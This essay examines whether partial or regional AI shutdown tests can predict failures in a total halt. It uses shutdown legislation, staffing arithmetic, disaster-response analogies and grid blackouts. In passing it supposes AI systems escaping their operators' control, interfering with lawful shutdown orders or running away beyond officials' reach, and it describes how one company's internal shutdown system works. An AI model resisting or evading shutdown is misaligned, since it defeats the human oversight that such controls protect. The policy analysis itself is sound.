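# Whether partial or regional AI shutdown tests can reveal failures that appear only at full scale

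## What is a partial AI shutdown test meant to prove?

A partial AI shutdown test is a planned withdrawal of real AI services from part of a society to see how the people there cope. Organisers usually want to learn about a total halt, which is the simultaneous withdrawal of all AI services across a whole country or a larger area. A government might order a total halt if an AI system escaped its operators' control. A war or a cyberattack on a few large suppliers could also cause one. Rehearsing a total halt at full scale would be expensive and dangerous, so the obvious alternative is to run smaller tests and combine their results, but the combined results may not show what would happen in a total halt.

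### Regional, sectoral and rolling tests

Partial tests come in three kinds. A regional test covers one area, such as a county that turns off all its AI for a day. A sectoral test covers one industry. For example, every hospital in the country might work without AI while every other industry keeps using it. A rolling test covers areas or industries one after another, such as one region a week until all have been tested.

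All of these tests use the fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that take over when AI is gone. In a hospital, that might be a typist for the discharge letters and a wall chart for the beds. But each kind of test strains the fallback differently. The county test affects the hospital, the ambulance dispatcher and the water utility on the same day, so it can expose problems that spread between them. The hospital test mostly misses these problems because the dispatcher and the drug wholesaler still have their AI. It does show whether all of a country's hospitals can find extra typists and nurses at once, which no single county can show. A rolling test covers the most overall, but only one part at a time. At one region a week, a country of fifty regions needs almost a year, and by then the first region may depend on AI far more than it did when it passed.

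A small test is easier than the real event for two reasons. The first is leakage, the use of AI or other help from outside the test area. People in the county carry phones that reach data centres elsewhere, and the local bank branch can send doubtful payments to a head office that still has AI. The second is that the test may be short. If the outage lasts a day, the county planning office can let applications pile up and clear them the next morning with the AI back on. The office may then pass more because the public was willing to wait than because its fallback worked well.

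### Which systems count as AI

An instruction to turn "all AI off" is unclear until someone lists the systems it covers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains both a wide definition and a narrow one. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" comes from a 2020 law and includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That takes in kinds of software decades older than ChatGPT, such as the programs that grid operators use to forecast demand and banks use to score card payments for fraud. However, the bill's shutdown duties apply only to "covered technology", meaning AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, so the forecasting and fraud programs would keep running.

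Suppose one county uses the narrow definition for its test and loses chat assistants, coding agents and tools that write up doctors' notes. Many of its workers remember doing those jobs themselves. A second county uses the wide definition and loses fraud scoring too. Its banks must either approve every payment or hold thousands of them for staff who have never checked payments by hand. Both counties could truthfully report a day without AI, but a pass in the first would be weak evidence about the second.

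Either definition is acceptable, but the organisers need to write down their list of systems before the test, keep it the same in every region, and avoid drawing conclusions about a total shutdown that covers more systems. Even a careful list will have gaps, since many organisations buy AI inside other products. A hospital manager, for example, may not know that the rota software sends requests to a language model.

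### Switching AI off and living without it

A partial AI shutdown test mainly provides evidence about whether society can work without AI. It provides less evidence about whether anyone can switch AI off, since blocking a service in one county for a day takes no great powers. Discussions of "kill switches" tend to conflate these two questions, but a country could have a perfect switch and hospitals that stop functioning within the hour, or excellent fallbacks and no lawful means of stopping a model. Most current policy concerns the ability to switch AI off.

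The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the clearest example. It was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress, and its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They want developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or stop those systems, and the government to have clear authority to order it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

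The bill would apply to companies that offer covered technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours,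 but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

The sponsors' text of 13 July doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown, or the hospitals and utilities that use their systems to practise operating through one. Nor does it require anyone to check beforehand that those users could manage. The closest it comes is requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to "consider" moving operations that depend on AI to a backup system or an earlier model, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Once an order goes out, the company must tell users, as far as practicable, how it might affect them, and the department must verify that the company complied.

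An order under the bill would also fall well short of a total halt. It would go to the company "at issue" after an incident, so competitors, smaller suppliers, and any models people have downloaded to their own machines would keep running.

The bill may not get far in its present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reported that two related bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. McEachran's article also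 advises organisations that use AI to have their own plans for a shutdown. This is sensible, but if every organisation plans alone, several could end up relying on the same temp agency.

Even the means of stopping an AI system are less ready than the bills might suggest. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity. They treat the power cut as the last of six steps, after measures such as revoking the system's credentials or having the developer shut the model down. They also point out that on-site backup power kept data centres running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. They fairly criticise current proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would do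 it, though this criticism still concerns only the shutdown itself.

AI companies' internal shutdown switches are getting faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system of the same name for the company's research computers, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explained the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*. Monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the machine that would produce it checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a layer that stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, requests are refused by default. The system is one of the precautions that OpenAI's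 *Managing frontier AI risk* laid out on 18 November, which range from sealed test environments during research to safeguards on released products.

Control Room governs research jobs, and OpenAI has separate ways of taking down its public services. Stopping a research job in 35 seconds therefore doesn't show how a pharmacy would manage without those services. If anything, a fast shutdown makes the fallback more important, because no hospital can call in staff in half a minute, while a shutdown that took a day to arrange would give some warning.

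Less has been written about living without AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, but that few people have attended to its resilience. The data centres that run AI in turn need power, water and telecommunications. Pendleton et al. also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. If they are right, a fallback that passes a test this year may be gone in three years, even if nobody decides to remove it.

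No government appears to have run a live test of society without AI, but several have held related exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. They faced criminals who were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and then a freely downloadable rival model that no government could restrain. The officials talked through decisions without shutting off any AI. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has also held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. The current US National Level Exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, concerns damage to infrastructure from terrorist-backed cyberattacks, according to a summary by the political news service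 Legis1 of a Congressional Research Service report. *Connected Under Pressure*, from CESER, the Energy Department's office for cybersecurity and emergency response, presents a drill closer to a shutdown test, on keeping in touch when normal communications fail. It doesn't involve AI, but the same format would suit an AI outage well.

Governments do not publish the results of the National Level Exercises, so they could quietly rehearse an AI outage on paper. A live test would be hard to hide from the people it affected.

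### From "each part passed" to "the whole will pass"

If a government runs a rolling test over ten regions and all ten pass, the tests have shown that each region coped while the other nine had AI. A minister who then announces that the country could live through a total halt is making a further claim, that each region would cope even if the other nine had no AI either.

There are 1,023 ways to withdraw AI from one or more of ten regions. The rolling test tried ten of them, withdrawing AI from one region at a time. Saturation is the share of regions or sectors from which AI is withdrawn at the same time, so it was 10 per cent in each of these tests and would be 100 per cent in a total halt. To conclude from the tests that the country would pass a total halt, the minister has to assume that how a region fares does not depend on how many other regions are also without AI. If that is true, and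 the tests resembled a total halt in length and in the systems withdrawn, ten separate passes do amount to a national pass. This assumption can fail in four ways.

- Shared reserves: several regions may each count on the same fallback capacity, such as one pool of relief staff, which can serve only some of them at once.
- Strain thresholds: a system may absorb the strain from one region and break under the strain from ten, perhaps starting a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one helps to cause the next.
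- Hidden common dependencies: the fallbacks of many regions may themselves rely on some AI service that stayed on throughout every partial test because it ran somewhere else.
- A restart that differs at scale: one region rejoins a country that is still working, whereas after a total halt every region has to restart at once, with a backlog and with nobody to lean on.

The hidden dependencies are hard to rule out by inspection because no one has a good map of them. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the United States does not formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure and so lacks the asset mapping that would come with that status. Strain thresholds are also hard to find, because a bare pass does not show how much more strain the system could have taken before it failed. A region that coped easily gets the same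 result as one that would have collapsed if a single dispatcher had been sick.

The main reason to settle for partial tests is that a full test could cause the harm it was meant to help prevent. Pendleton and his co-authors observe that when an AI model fails at a bank, somebody may get an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can leave people without power or water. A live national test would risk such utility failures everywhere on the same day, when neighbouring regions couldn't help each other as they usually do. It would also leave the country's computer networks without AI defences while attackers abroad kept their AI. If the restart went badly, calling off the test might not end the outage.

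A county test is much easier to recover from than a total halt. If the dispatch room starts losing emergency calls, the organisers can turn the AI back on and borrow dispatchers from a neighbouring county. They can also repair what broke and try again a month later. They can compare the county with a similar one that kept its AI, whereas a total halt leaves no region with AI to compare against. Many of the faults they find will be mundane, like a paper form that nobody has printed since 2024 or an emergency number that now reaches a chatbot. Those faults would also do harm in a total halt, and the organisers can fix them without a theory of how the parts relate to the whole.

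## Why can fallback staff pass every regional test and still run short in a total halt?

Suppose a country of ten regions wants to practise working without AI. Without it, each region needs 100 extra people a day to type up notes, check payments, draw up rotas and answer telephones. Each has 60 of its own and plans to borrow the other 40 from a shared national pool of 100.

The organisers test one region first. It uses its own 60 staff, borrows 40 from the pool and gets through the day, while the other 60 pool staff stay at home. A week later the next region does the same, and after ten weeks all ten have passed. Every pass is genuine, but the outcome changes quickly when several regions lose AI on the same day.

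| Regions without AI | Staff needed | Regions' own staff | Needed from the pool of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Pass |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 80 | Pass |
| 3 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 20 short |
| 10 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 short |

Any two regions can manage a halt at the same time, but no three can, so the country fails at a saturation of 30 per cent. Of the 1,023 possible combinations of regions, only 55 would succeed: the ten single regions and the 45 pairs. A rolling test covers only the single regions, so it includes none of the 968 combinations that would fail.

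In a total halt, 700 people must do the work of 1,000. Sharing the pool equally would leave each region with 70 people. If the pool went to the first regions to call, two would get all the help they needed, another would get half the help it needed, and the other seven would each have only their original 60 people.

### How a shortfall becomes a queue

Each day of the total halt leaves 300 person-days of work undone. Some of that work won't need doing later, such as answering a question about opening hours. If most of it will, the backlog after ten days is close to 3,000 person-days, which 700 people would need more than four days to clear even if nothing else came in. A planning application that arrives then has to wait behind that backlog. After thirty days the wait is almost thirteen days. Emergency calls can't wait in a queue like this, so for them the shortfall does harm on the first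 day.

Delays also appear before the staff run out. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single worker who takes jobs in the order they arrive, when the arrivals are random and the jobs vary in length in a standard way:

average wait = average job length × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the clerk's time that the jobs take up. When a clerk is busy half the time, the average wait is one job length. At 80 per cent the wait is four job lengths, at 90 per cent nine and at 95 per cent nineteen. Jobs arrive in clumps, and a clerk with little idle time takes a long time to clear each one. When ρ reaches 1, the average wait has no limit and the queue keeps growing. In the invented country's total halt, ρ is 1,000/700, or about 1.4.

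Suppose the whole pool is on call for whichever regions are in the test. One region then has 160 people to do the work of 100, so ρ is 0.625 and the formula gives a wait of about 1.7 job lengths. Two regions have 220 people to do the work of 200, so ρ is 0.91 and the wait is ten job lengths. At the same ρ, waits are much shorter with a large team than with a lone clerk, because somebody is usually about to finish a job, but they still rise steeply as the team nears full use. Two regions could therefore both pass while the public waited several times longer than in either region's own test.

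Something like this happened in San Diego in May 2021, when ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, hit a health system with four hospitals. The hospitals lost their electronic records and imaging systems, went back to paper and sent ambulances elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in a neighbouring health system that the attackers had not hit. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, daily visits there rose 15 per cent and ambulance arrivals rose 35 per cent. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360.

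This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that spring may explain part of the increase. Ambulance patients also tend to be sicker, which would lengthen waits even if the number of visits hadn't changed. Still, the neighbouring hospitals protected their most urgent patients. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan stayed at 18 or 19 minutes.

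The four attacked hospitals accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges, so most of the region's hospitals still had working computers and could take the overflow. An inspector who visited only those four would have missed the crowded waiting rooms at nearby hospitals. Similarly, a hospital could pass a regional AI test because its patients had gone to a neighbour that still had AI. In a total halt, the neighbour would lose its AI too and would need somewhere to send its own patients.

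### What ten passes prove

Ten passes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, even about single regions. Suppose the tests are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failing. The chance of ten straight passes is then (1 − *p*)^10, which falls below 5 per cent only if *p* is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence, ten passes are compatible with a region that would fail one test in four. To push the upper bound on *p* below 5 per cent, the country would need 59 passes in a row, almost six full rounds of the rolling test.

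Real rolling tests would not be fully independent or alike either. The same pool staff would serve region after region and would be better at the work by the tenth week, and managers in later regions would have heard what went wrong in earlier ones. Both effects are good for the country, but they make later passes weaker evidence of how an unpractised region would do.

More rounds wouldn't help answer the minister's question. In the invented country, the true chance of a single region failing its test is zero. A thousand rounds would produce ten thousand passes and an upper bound on that chance of about 0.03 per cent, yet the country would still fail on the first day of a total halt. The bound applies to a region that loses AI while the other nine keep theirs. Multiplying ten such chances together wouldn't give the chance for the whole country, because staff borrowed by one region are unavailable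 to the others.

### When everyone called on the same reserve

The closest real match to the invented country is hurricane evacuation in the American South. After Hurricane Charley in 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed hospital and nursing home administrators in Florida and Mississippi. Many had contracts with transport companies to move their patients, but GAO's *Disaster Preparedness* (2006) reports that in several communities the companies had signed similar contracts with other facilities nearby. One company might have been able to empty one nursing home, but there were too few vehicles when several facilities had to evacuate at once.

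The storms also wrecked some vehicles, and one bus company wanted 24 hours' notice, so double booking was not the only problem. GAO's evidence comes from only 14 facilities, too few to show how common the overlapping contracts were. But each administrator could have shown an inspector a valid contract, and a drill at any one facility would probably have gone well.

Federal backup would not necessarily have helped. Federal officials told GAO that they would hire ambulances and helicopters from private firms near the disaster, so they could end up competing with state and local authorities for the same vehicles. Local officials in Mississippi did better with a national ambulance company, which sent extra ambulances from Texas and Alabama. That worked because the company had ambulances outside the disaster area, but a total halt of AI would leave no unaffected area in the country to send help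 from.

American states normally lend each other staff on a large scale through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). The agreement covers pay, liability and professional licences, so a nurse from Ohio can work legally in Florida. EMAC's own history records 67,000 people sent to help after the hurricanes of 2005, 16,556 in the 2017 hurricane season and 6,287 after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Between 2016 and 2019 every state but one sent help to another, according to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020).

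COVID-19 was different because it struck every state. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had to manage 57 major disaster declarations at the same time, including one for every state, and all ten of its regional coordination centres were working at once, according to the agency's account of its first assessment of the response. Medical staff largely stopped moving through the compact. Trina Sheets, who heads the association that runs it, told CSG Midwest that states' medical resources "needed to be kept close to home". NEMA's *EMAC Committee Meeting Notes* (2020) record that by December 2020 the states had no medical resources to share and had rarely deployed anyone for COVID. Yet since March they had sent each other more than 3,000 people for wildfires, floods, hurricanes and civil unrest. The compact was still working, but there was a shortage of the medical staff that every state needed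 at the same time.

The sharing that did happen depended on the virus peaking at different times in different places. In April 2020 California lent ventilators to at least six states, including New York and New Jersey, according to NEMA's *California Shares Lifesaving Ventilators with Hard Hit States Through EMAC* (2020). By July California was one of five states short of skilled medical staff. Gaynor (2020), in *Administrator Gaynor's Letter to State Directors and Agencies*, asked other states, especially those past the worst of their outbreaks, to approve the five states' requests. Regions could not take turns like this in a total halt, because AI would stop in all of them on the same day.

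The next summer's wave brought many requests at once. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska seeks out of state medical personnel amid virus surge* (2021) reported that Alaska asked for more than 470 outside medical workers, with no guarantee of getting them, while other states made similar requests. At one point Ohio had requests from five states for hospital staff, according to an undated notice from Ohio Emergency Medical Services. The federal government was short of staff too. FEMA's *Medical Staffing Requests Advisory* (2021) listed thirteen steps that a state had to consider before asking for federal medical staff, including appealing to hospital systems nationwide, recalling retirees, using the compact and asking neighbouring states' National Guards. Each step was reasonable for one state, but several of them led every state to ask for the same people.

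Some places did get the help they asked for. In mid-August 2021, 73 Mississippi hospitals had asked the state for more than 1,450 workers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mississippi hospitals request more than 1,450 healthcare workers to address staff shortage*. The following week the state began sending 1,046 nurses, respiratory therapists and others to 50 hospitals and expected to meet all the requests within days, as the Mississippi Emergency Management Agency (2021) announced. As under the invented country's call-first rule, one state can get enough staff from a shared reserve that is far too small for all the states together.

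COVID is an imperfect guide to an AI outage. It made medical staff ill and filled the wards with patients. Losing AI would do neither directly, so a total halt should be easier in those respects. But its timing would be harder to handle, and it would affect a wider range of work, since the pandemic strained hospitals far more than payroll offices.

### Crews, repair technicians and the length of each job

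Wildfire agencies have long rationed a shared reserve, and they publish figures on it. When local crews can't contain a fire, they ask a national centre in Idaho for help from other regions. In 2025 the centre received 2,126 requests for crews, filled 1,530 and could not fill 332, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Annual Report 2025*. Requesters or dispatchers cancelled the other 264. About 16 per cent of requests therefore went unfilled in a year when the country never reached Preparedness Level 5, the highest level on the agencies' scale of national strain.

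The annual figures don't show the unfilled share simply rising with the preparedness level. In 2023, another year without a day at Level 5, the centre could not fill 550 of 2,022 crew requests, or 27 per cent, according to *Incident Management Team Mobilizations*. Annual totals also combine quiet weeks with severe ones and hide differences between places. Wildfire Today reported that in 2019, a mild year, the unfilled share was 15 per cent nationally and 42 per cent in Northern California.

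The peaks give clearer evidence. BLM's *National Preparedness Levels* (2024) says the agencies went to Level 5 on 18 July 2024, when large fires were burning in several parts of the country and more seemed likely. By 26 July, 2,417 requests for important firefighting resources had gone unfilled, according to a dispatcher's data quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *As Millions of Acres Burn* (2024). In August 2026, during a record season, the national coordinating group wrote that it could not "provide all requested resources for every fire". *Firefighting resources are 'critically low' in record fire year* (Rahim, 2026) reported that 76 large fires were uncontained and that at times all 38 of the specialist teams that run the biggest fires were committed.

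The teams were also staying at each fire longer than planned, which leaves fewer available even when the total number of teams stays the same. If 38 teams each stay two weeks, an average of 19 come free each week, but fewer than 13 do if they stay three. Pool staff in an AI outage could be held up in the same way. A relief clerk who needs one day to clear a desk in a regional test may need three in a total halt, because the office next door is also behind and isn't returning her calls. The same number of staff would then serve fewer regions, even before additional regions asked for help.

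The 2026 shortage had causes besides simultaneous fires. The federal government had cut 3,400 Forest Service employees the year before, although officials said they had spared frontline firefighters. Firefighting still shows why shared reserves are attractive in ordinary times. In late 2019, after the American season had died down, the United States sent 85 people to fires in Australia, according to Wildfire Today. Pooling reserves saves money only when places need them at different times.

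On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the computers had crashed too early in their start-up to download a correction. Somebody had to go to each of those machines, start it in a special mode and delete a file. If all 8.5 million computers had needed 15 minutes of this work, the repairs would have taken more than two million hours.

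A company that had rehearsed such a crash in one office could have sent technicians from its other offices or hired a contractor. During the CrowdStrike outage, the other offices had crashed too, and the contractor's other clients also needed help. CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but that did little for machines already waiting for a technician. Similarly, a rapid decision to restore AI would still leave people to work through the regional backlogs.

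### Could a government just add up the numbers?

The government in the ten-region example could have found the shortage without a test. It could have asked each region how many staff it needed and how many it had, added 600 to 100, and compared the total with 1,000. This takes an afternoon and endangers no one. The same check would also have exposed the overlapping bus contracts in Florida and Mississippi. Any government planning regional tests should do this sum first, and if the total falls short, there is no reason to wait for a live failure.

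Even if the sum shows enough staff, it is only as reliable as the lists behind it. The interstate compact keeps an inventory of aid packages that states say they are ready to send. In December 2020 it held more than 400 packages, but an official told the committee that "probably only 250" rested on good data, according to NEMA's notes. Professionals maintained that inventory for real emergencies, so a list of people who could stand in for AI would probably start out worse.

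Some fallback workers will be on more than one list. Texas spent $5.36 billion of federal relief money on sending nurses and other staff to its hospitals during the pandemic, and some 14,000 of them were working across the state in early February 2021, according to The Texas Tribune (2021). They came through staffing agencies. *Hospitals run low on nurses as they get swamped with COVID* (Spencer, Kelleher and Selsky, 2021) reported that August that hospitals in the worst-hit areas were losing nurses to well-paid temporary jobs in other states. A planner who added one state's hospital staff to another state's agency staff could easily have counted the same nurse twice. Planners could make similar mistakes when counting fallback staff for AI. A retired bookkeeper may have signed up with her old bank, the county and a temp agency, and all three could truthfully report her as available.

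Other fallback staff will be on the list but no longer able to do the job well. The US Forest Service said in 2024 that it had reached 101 per cent of its hiring goal, while firefighters described badly depleted crews. Asked about the difference, a spokesperson told ProPublica that experienced leaders had left and critical roles had gaps. *Firefighters sound alarm as US faces critical staffing shortage* (Canon, 2026) reports similar complaints from firefighters two years later, when officials again said the workforce was strong. Headcounts are likely to be even more misleading for work that AI has taken over, because a clerk can keep her job title for years after she last did the job by hand.

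Some people also won't come. One Florida hospital's relief staff did not report for work after Hurricane Charley, its administrator told GAO. After Katrina, a hospital team in Mississippi expected to stay for a few days but stayed for fourteen because nobody could replace it. In November 2020, more than 900 Mayo Clinic staff in the Midwest caught COVID within two weeks, according to Good Morning America. An AI outage wouldn't cause infections or flooded roads, but parents might have to stay at home if schools and care services were struggling too.

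Modest errors of these kinds add up quickly in the invented country. Suppose that 50 of the 100 pool staff are also among the regions' own staff, five in each region. The real total is then 650 people, not 700. If one in ten fails to turn up, 585 remain. If those 585 work at four-fifths of the planned pace because they are out of practice, they do the work of 468. The shortfall grows from 300 to 532, which leaves more than half the work undone.

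A regional test would still end in a pass. Only 54 of the region's own 60 people turn up, but about 85 pool members join them from elsewhere, and together they do the work of about 111 people when the region needs 100. If the organisers record only "pass", they learn nothing about the errors in the plan. If they also record how many people the region borrowed, they will see that it took 71 from the pool instead of the planned 40. At that rate, ten regions would need 710 people from a pool of 100, compared with 400 under the original plan. Live tests and arithmetic work well together because the tests correct the pace and attendance figures used in the arithmetic.

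Even careful organisers would miss the double counting in a regional test. A pool member who works in one of the other nine regions is free to travel during the test, because her own office still has AI. To find the overlap, someone has to compare the names on the ten regional lists with those on the pool's list.

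## Can large cascades be foreseen from small ones?

A planner could have found the invented country's staff shortage by adding up lists, because ten regions claimed the same pool of staff. Cascades are harder to find on paper. They depend on coupling, the links through which trouble in one sector or region causes trouble in another, and a link may go unnoticed until a failure spreads through it. Small cascades are common, so a government might hope to learn from them how a large one would unfold. Electricity grids are the best place to check whether this works, because engineers have logged grid failures for decades and reconstructed the worst ones second by second.

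### How a blackout spreads

When a power line disconnects, people keep using as much electricity as before, so the line's current shifts to other lines almost at once. Lines and power stations have relays, devices that disconnect them if the current or voltage passes a set limit. Relays keep equipment from burning out, but each one reacts only to conditions at its own location. If the shifted current pushes a second line past its limit, that line disconnects too, and fewer lines are left to carry the same load.

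A cascade of this kind cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. In its 2004 final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees in a little over half an hour. A software failure had disabled the alarms in the local control room, so the operators didn't realise how weak their grid had become. The current shifted to smaller lines, which began to fail. Soon after four o'clock another major line disconnected, and most of the blackout followed within about seven minutes.

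The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between an alternating-current grid and the coils and capacitors connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it.

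ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The table is based on the panel's findings as reported in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation sets Iberia swinging against the rest of Europe |
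| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lose 208 MW, and local grids draw about 317 MW more |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the European grid |
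| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The operators had helped create the conditions for this cascade while dealing with the oscillations. They cut exports and reconnected lines they had switched off earlier. Both steps calmed the oscillations, but they also reduced the current on each line, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

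Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran in a mode that tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of voltage. When they cut output at 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power just before it disconnected. Without that absorption, the voltage rose at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them, and the disconnections spread across the southwest. Automatic systems began to cut off customers, the usual remedy for a power shortage, but the main problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers raised it further. Bialek notes that the grid would have collapsed even if those systems had not acted.

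About 90 seconds after the first disconnections, Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was 100 per cent of the load in each country according to Digital Substation. Portugal's grid took about 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 16. Engineers tried to restart several Spanish regions from power stations inside them, but attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. France and Morocco also supplied power.

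ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage in Spain that day, fewer than usual, and several absorbed less reactive power than the operator had asked for. Reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but about 42 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and staff had to reconnect it by hand. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European ceiling is 420. This left little or no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants would disconnect. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them below the legal limits. Rooftop solar systems, which the operators couldn't monitor, also disconnected. According to the panel, none of these weaknesses alone would have brought the system down, so an inspector who tested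 each one separately could have passed them all.

Portugal would have passed a regional test too. Its larger renewable plants helped control voltage, and no generator there disconnected before 12:33:18. Six seconds later, Portugal and Spain had lost their last connection to the rest of Europe.

Grid operators run something much like a rolling test all day. Under the "N-1" rule, a grid must survive the loss of any one major component, and operators check this by simulating the losses one at a time. Digital Substation reports that the Iberian grid was N-1 secure by every such calculation on the morning of the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that the accumulated circumstances went far beyond what N-1 covers. This is a fair defence of the operator, but it also implies that the simulations of single losses had revealed little about whether the grid could survive several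 together.

### Did smaller disturbances give warning?

On 22 April, six days before the blackout, high voltage disconnected ten railway substations, an oil refinery at Cartagena and four solar plants, according to *Resumen del informe preliminar* (Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, 2025). At least ten high-speed trains were stranded near Madrid (Claims Journal, 2025). Companies also told a Spanish government committee about unstable voltages on 31 January, 19 March and 24 April.

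Control-room staff had noticed warning signs before the blackout. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) quotes Red Eléctrica staff describing the January event as "a very strong oscillation". In another call, on 7 April, people worried about a "tipping point". But they were worried about inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep the grid's frequency steady, and Bialek concludes that inertia was adequate on 28 April and played no part in the blackout.

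An older incident more closely resembled the Iberian blackout, though the grid survived it. In July 2021 a fault in France cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of the European grid, and about 1 GW of generation in Spain disconnected because of high voltage, according to EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025). Power Magazine also reports that the panel saw such strong similarities between the blackout and a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe that its first two recommendations amended ones written after that incident.

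Yet the official measures registered no problem until shortly before the blackout. The government committee found that transmission voltages appeared to have stayed within legal limits until 12:30. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) adds that the oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria on Europe's scale for grading grid incidents. Even the final surge didn't count as a voltage violation in Spain, because the voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds and the scale counts only excesses that last longer than 30 seconds.

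A different measure might have given warning of the blackout. In *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026) propose watching how fast the voltage changes as well as how high it is. By their measure, 22 and 24 April were abnormal, and the morning of 28 April was worse, deteriorating further from about nine o'clock. 5 May was normal again, after Red Eléctrica had changed how it ran the grid. They chose the measure after the blackout, knowing which days it should flag, so its false alarm rate is still unknown. Voltage swings returned in autumn 2025, but Red Eléctrica said they stayed within acceptable limits and did not threaten supply, according to Spain in English (2025). If an operator treated every swing as the start of a national blackout, people would soon ignore the warnings.

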